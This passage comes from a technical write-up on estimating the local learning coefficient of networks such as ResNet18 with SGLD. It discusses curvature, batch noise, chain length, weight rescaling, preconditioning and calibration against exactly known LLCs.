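where f is a direction's curvature, approximated from the Fisher information matrix, and c is a constant set to 0.1. This has the same form as the finite-chain formula at equilibrium. The rank correlation with the SGLD estimate was 0.82 for the feed-forward layers and 0.79 for the attention layers. A simple count of active directions, which ignores how strongly they curve, had a correlation of only 0.29. With seven optimizers these correlations are imprecise, but they support the view that SGLD estimates depend on the amount of curvature as well as on the number of curved directions.

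### The sampler's batch size

Noise from the sampler's own batches appears to be a much smaller problem. When Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on the small ReLU network described earlier, the estimates agreed even though SGLD used batches of only 32 examples.

A rough calculation suggests the same is true for ResNet18. With batches of 2,048, the variance that batch noise adds per step in a given direction is about 0.0005σ² times the variance of SGLD's injected noise, where σ² is the variance of the per-example gradients in that direction. If these gradient variances sum to 1,000 over all directions, batch noise raises the estimate by about 0.3. Even if they were a hundred times larger, the error would be about 26, compared with estimates in the thousands.

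### Separating the sampler from the networks

The most direct control is a longer chain. With 30,000 steps, the curvature at which a direction is 63% equilibrated falls from 0.36 to 0.036. If the gap between the estimates at two learning rates shrinks steadily as the chains get longer, slow sampling caused at least part of it. A gap that stays the same would be harder to explain by slow sampling. But longer chains have more time to move downhill from an endpoint that isn't a minimum, so this control works best on networks with almost no excess loss.

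Running a longer chain takes a manageable amount of compute if one estimates the LLC only at the end of training. A chain of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 processes the equivalent of 123 passes through the training images. Each run in the learning-rate sweep has 30 such chains, for a total of about 3,700 passes, while training itself takes 307. One chain of 30,000 steps at the final checkpoint would take about 1,200 passes.

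One could measure the effect of weight scale without further training by multiplying the convolutional weights of a single endpoint by ½, 1 and 2, then estimating the LLC of each copy with the settings from the sweep. If the network stores running averages for batch normalization, they need rescaling too. The copies compute almost exactly the same function and have the same true LLC, so any systematic difference between their estimates comes from the sampler. Comparing that difference with the weight lengths in the sweep would show how much of the trend weight scale could explain.

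Batch normalization also makes it possible to remove the effect by rescaling every convolutional filter to the same length in all the networks before sampling. This leaves the networks' outputs almost unchanged. The length is arbitrary, but it does not depend on how noisy the training was.

Preconditioning helps with differences in curvature that remain after this rescaling. RMSProp-SGLD is a natural choice given its benchmark results, but alone it would only partly correct for weight scale. Doubling the weights halves their gradients, so RMSProp roughly doubles the step size, but a full correction would quadruple it. In directions that the chain has barely explored, the contribution to the estimate would therefore still halve, compared with falling to a quarter if the step size were unchanged.

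The values of nβ and γ define the sampler's target distribution, so they should be the same for all networks. The step size and chain length affect only how accurately the sampler approximates that distribution, so calibrating them separately for each endpoint is consistent with treating every network alike. One could tune them until the acceptance probability is in the recommended range, the loss trace is flat, and doubling the chain length no longer changes the estimate. Shirodkar's calibration also varied γ, so some of those estimates may refer to different distributions.

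The sampler could also be tuned on models whose LLC is known exactly. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) derived exact LLCs for the part of an attention layer that decides which inputs to attend to. This part multiplies two weight matrices of size d × k, and if both have full rank and the data are varied enough, the LLC is (2dk − k²)/2. For d = 64 and k = 8, this is 480. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the LLC at 480 but changes the curvature a great deal. A sampler that returned about 480 for every rescaled copy would be a safer choice for comparing networks whose weights differ in scale, though Varadarajan and colleagues didn't run a sampler on these examples.
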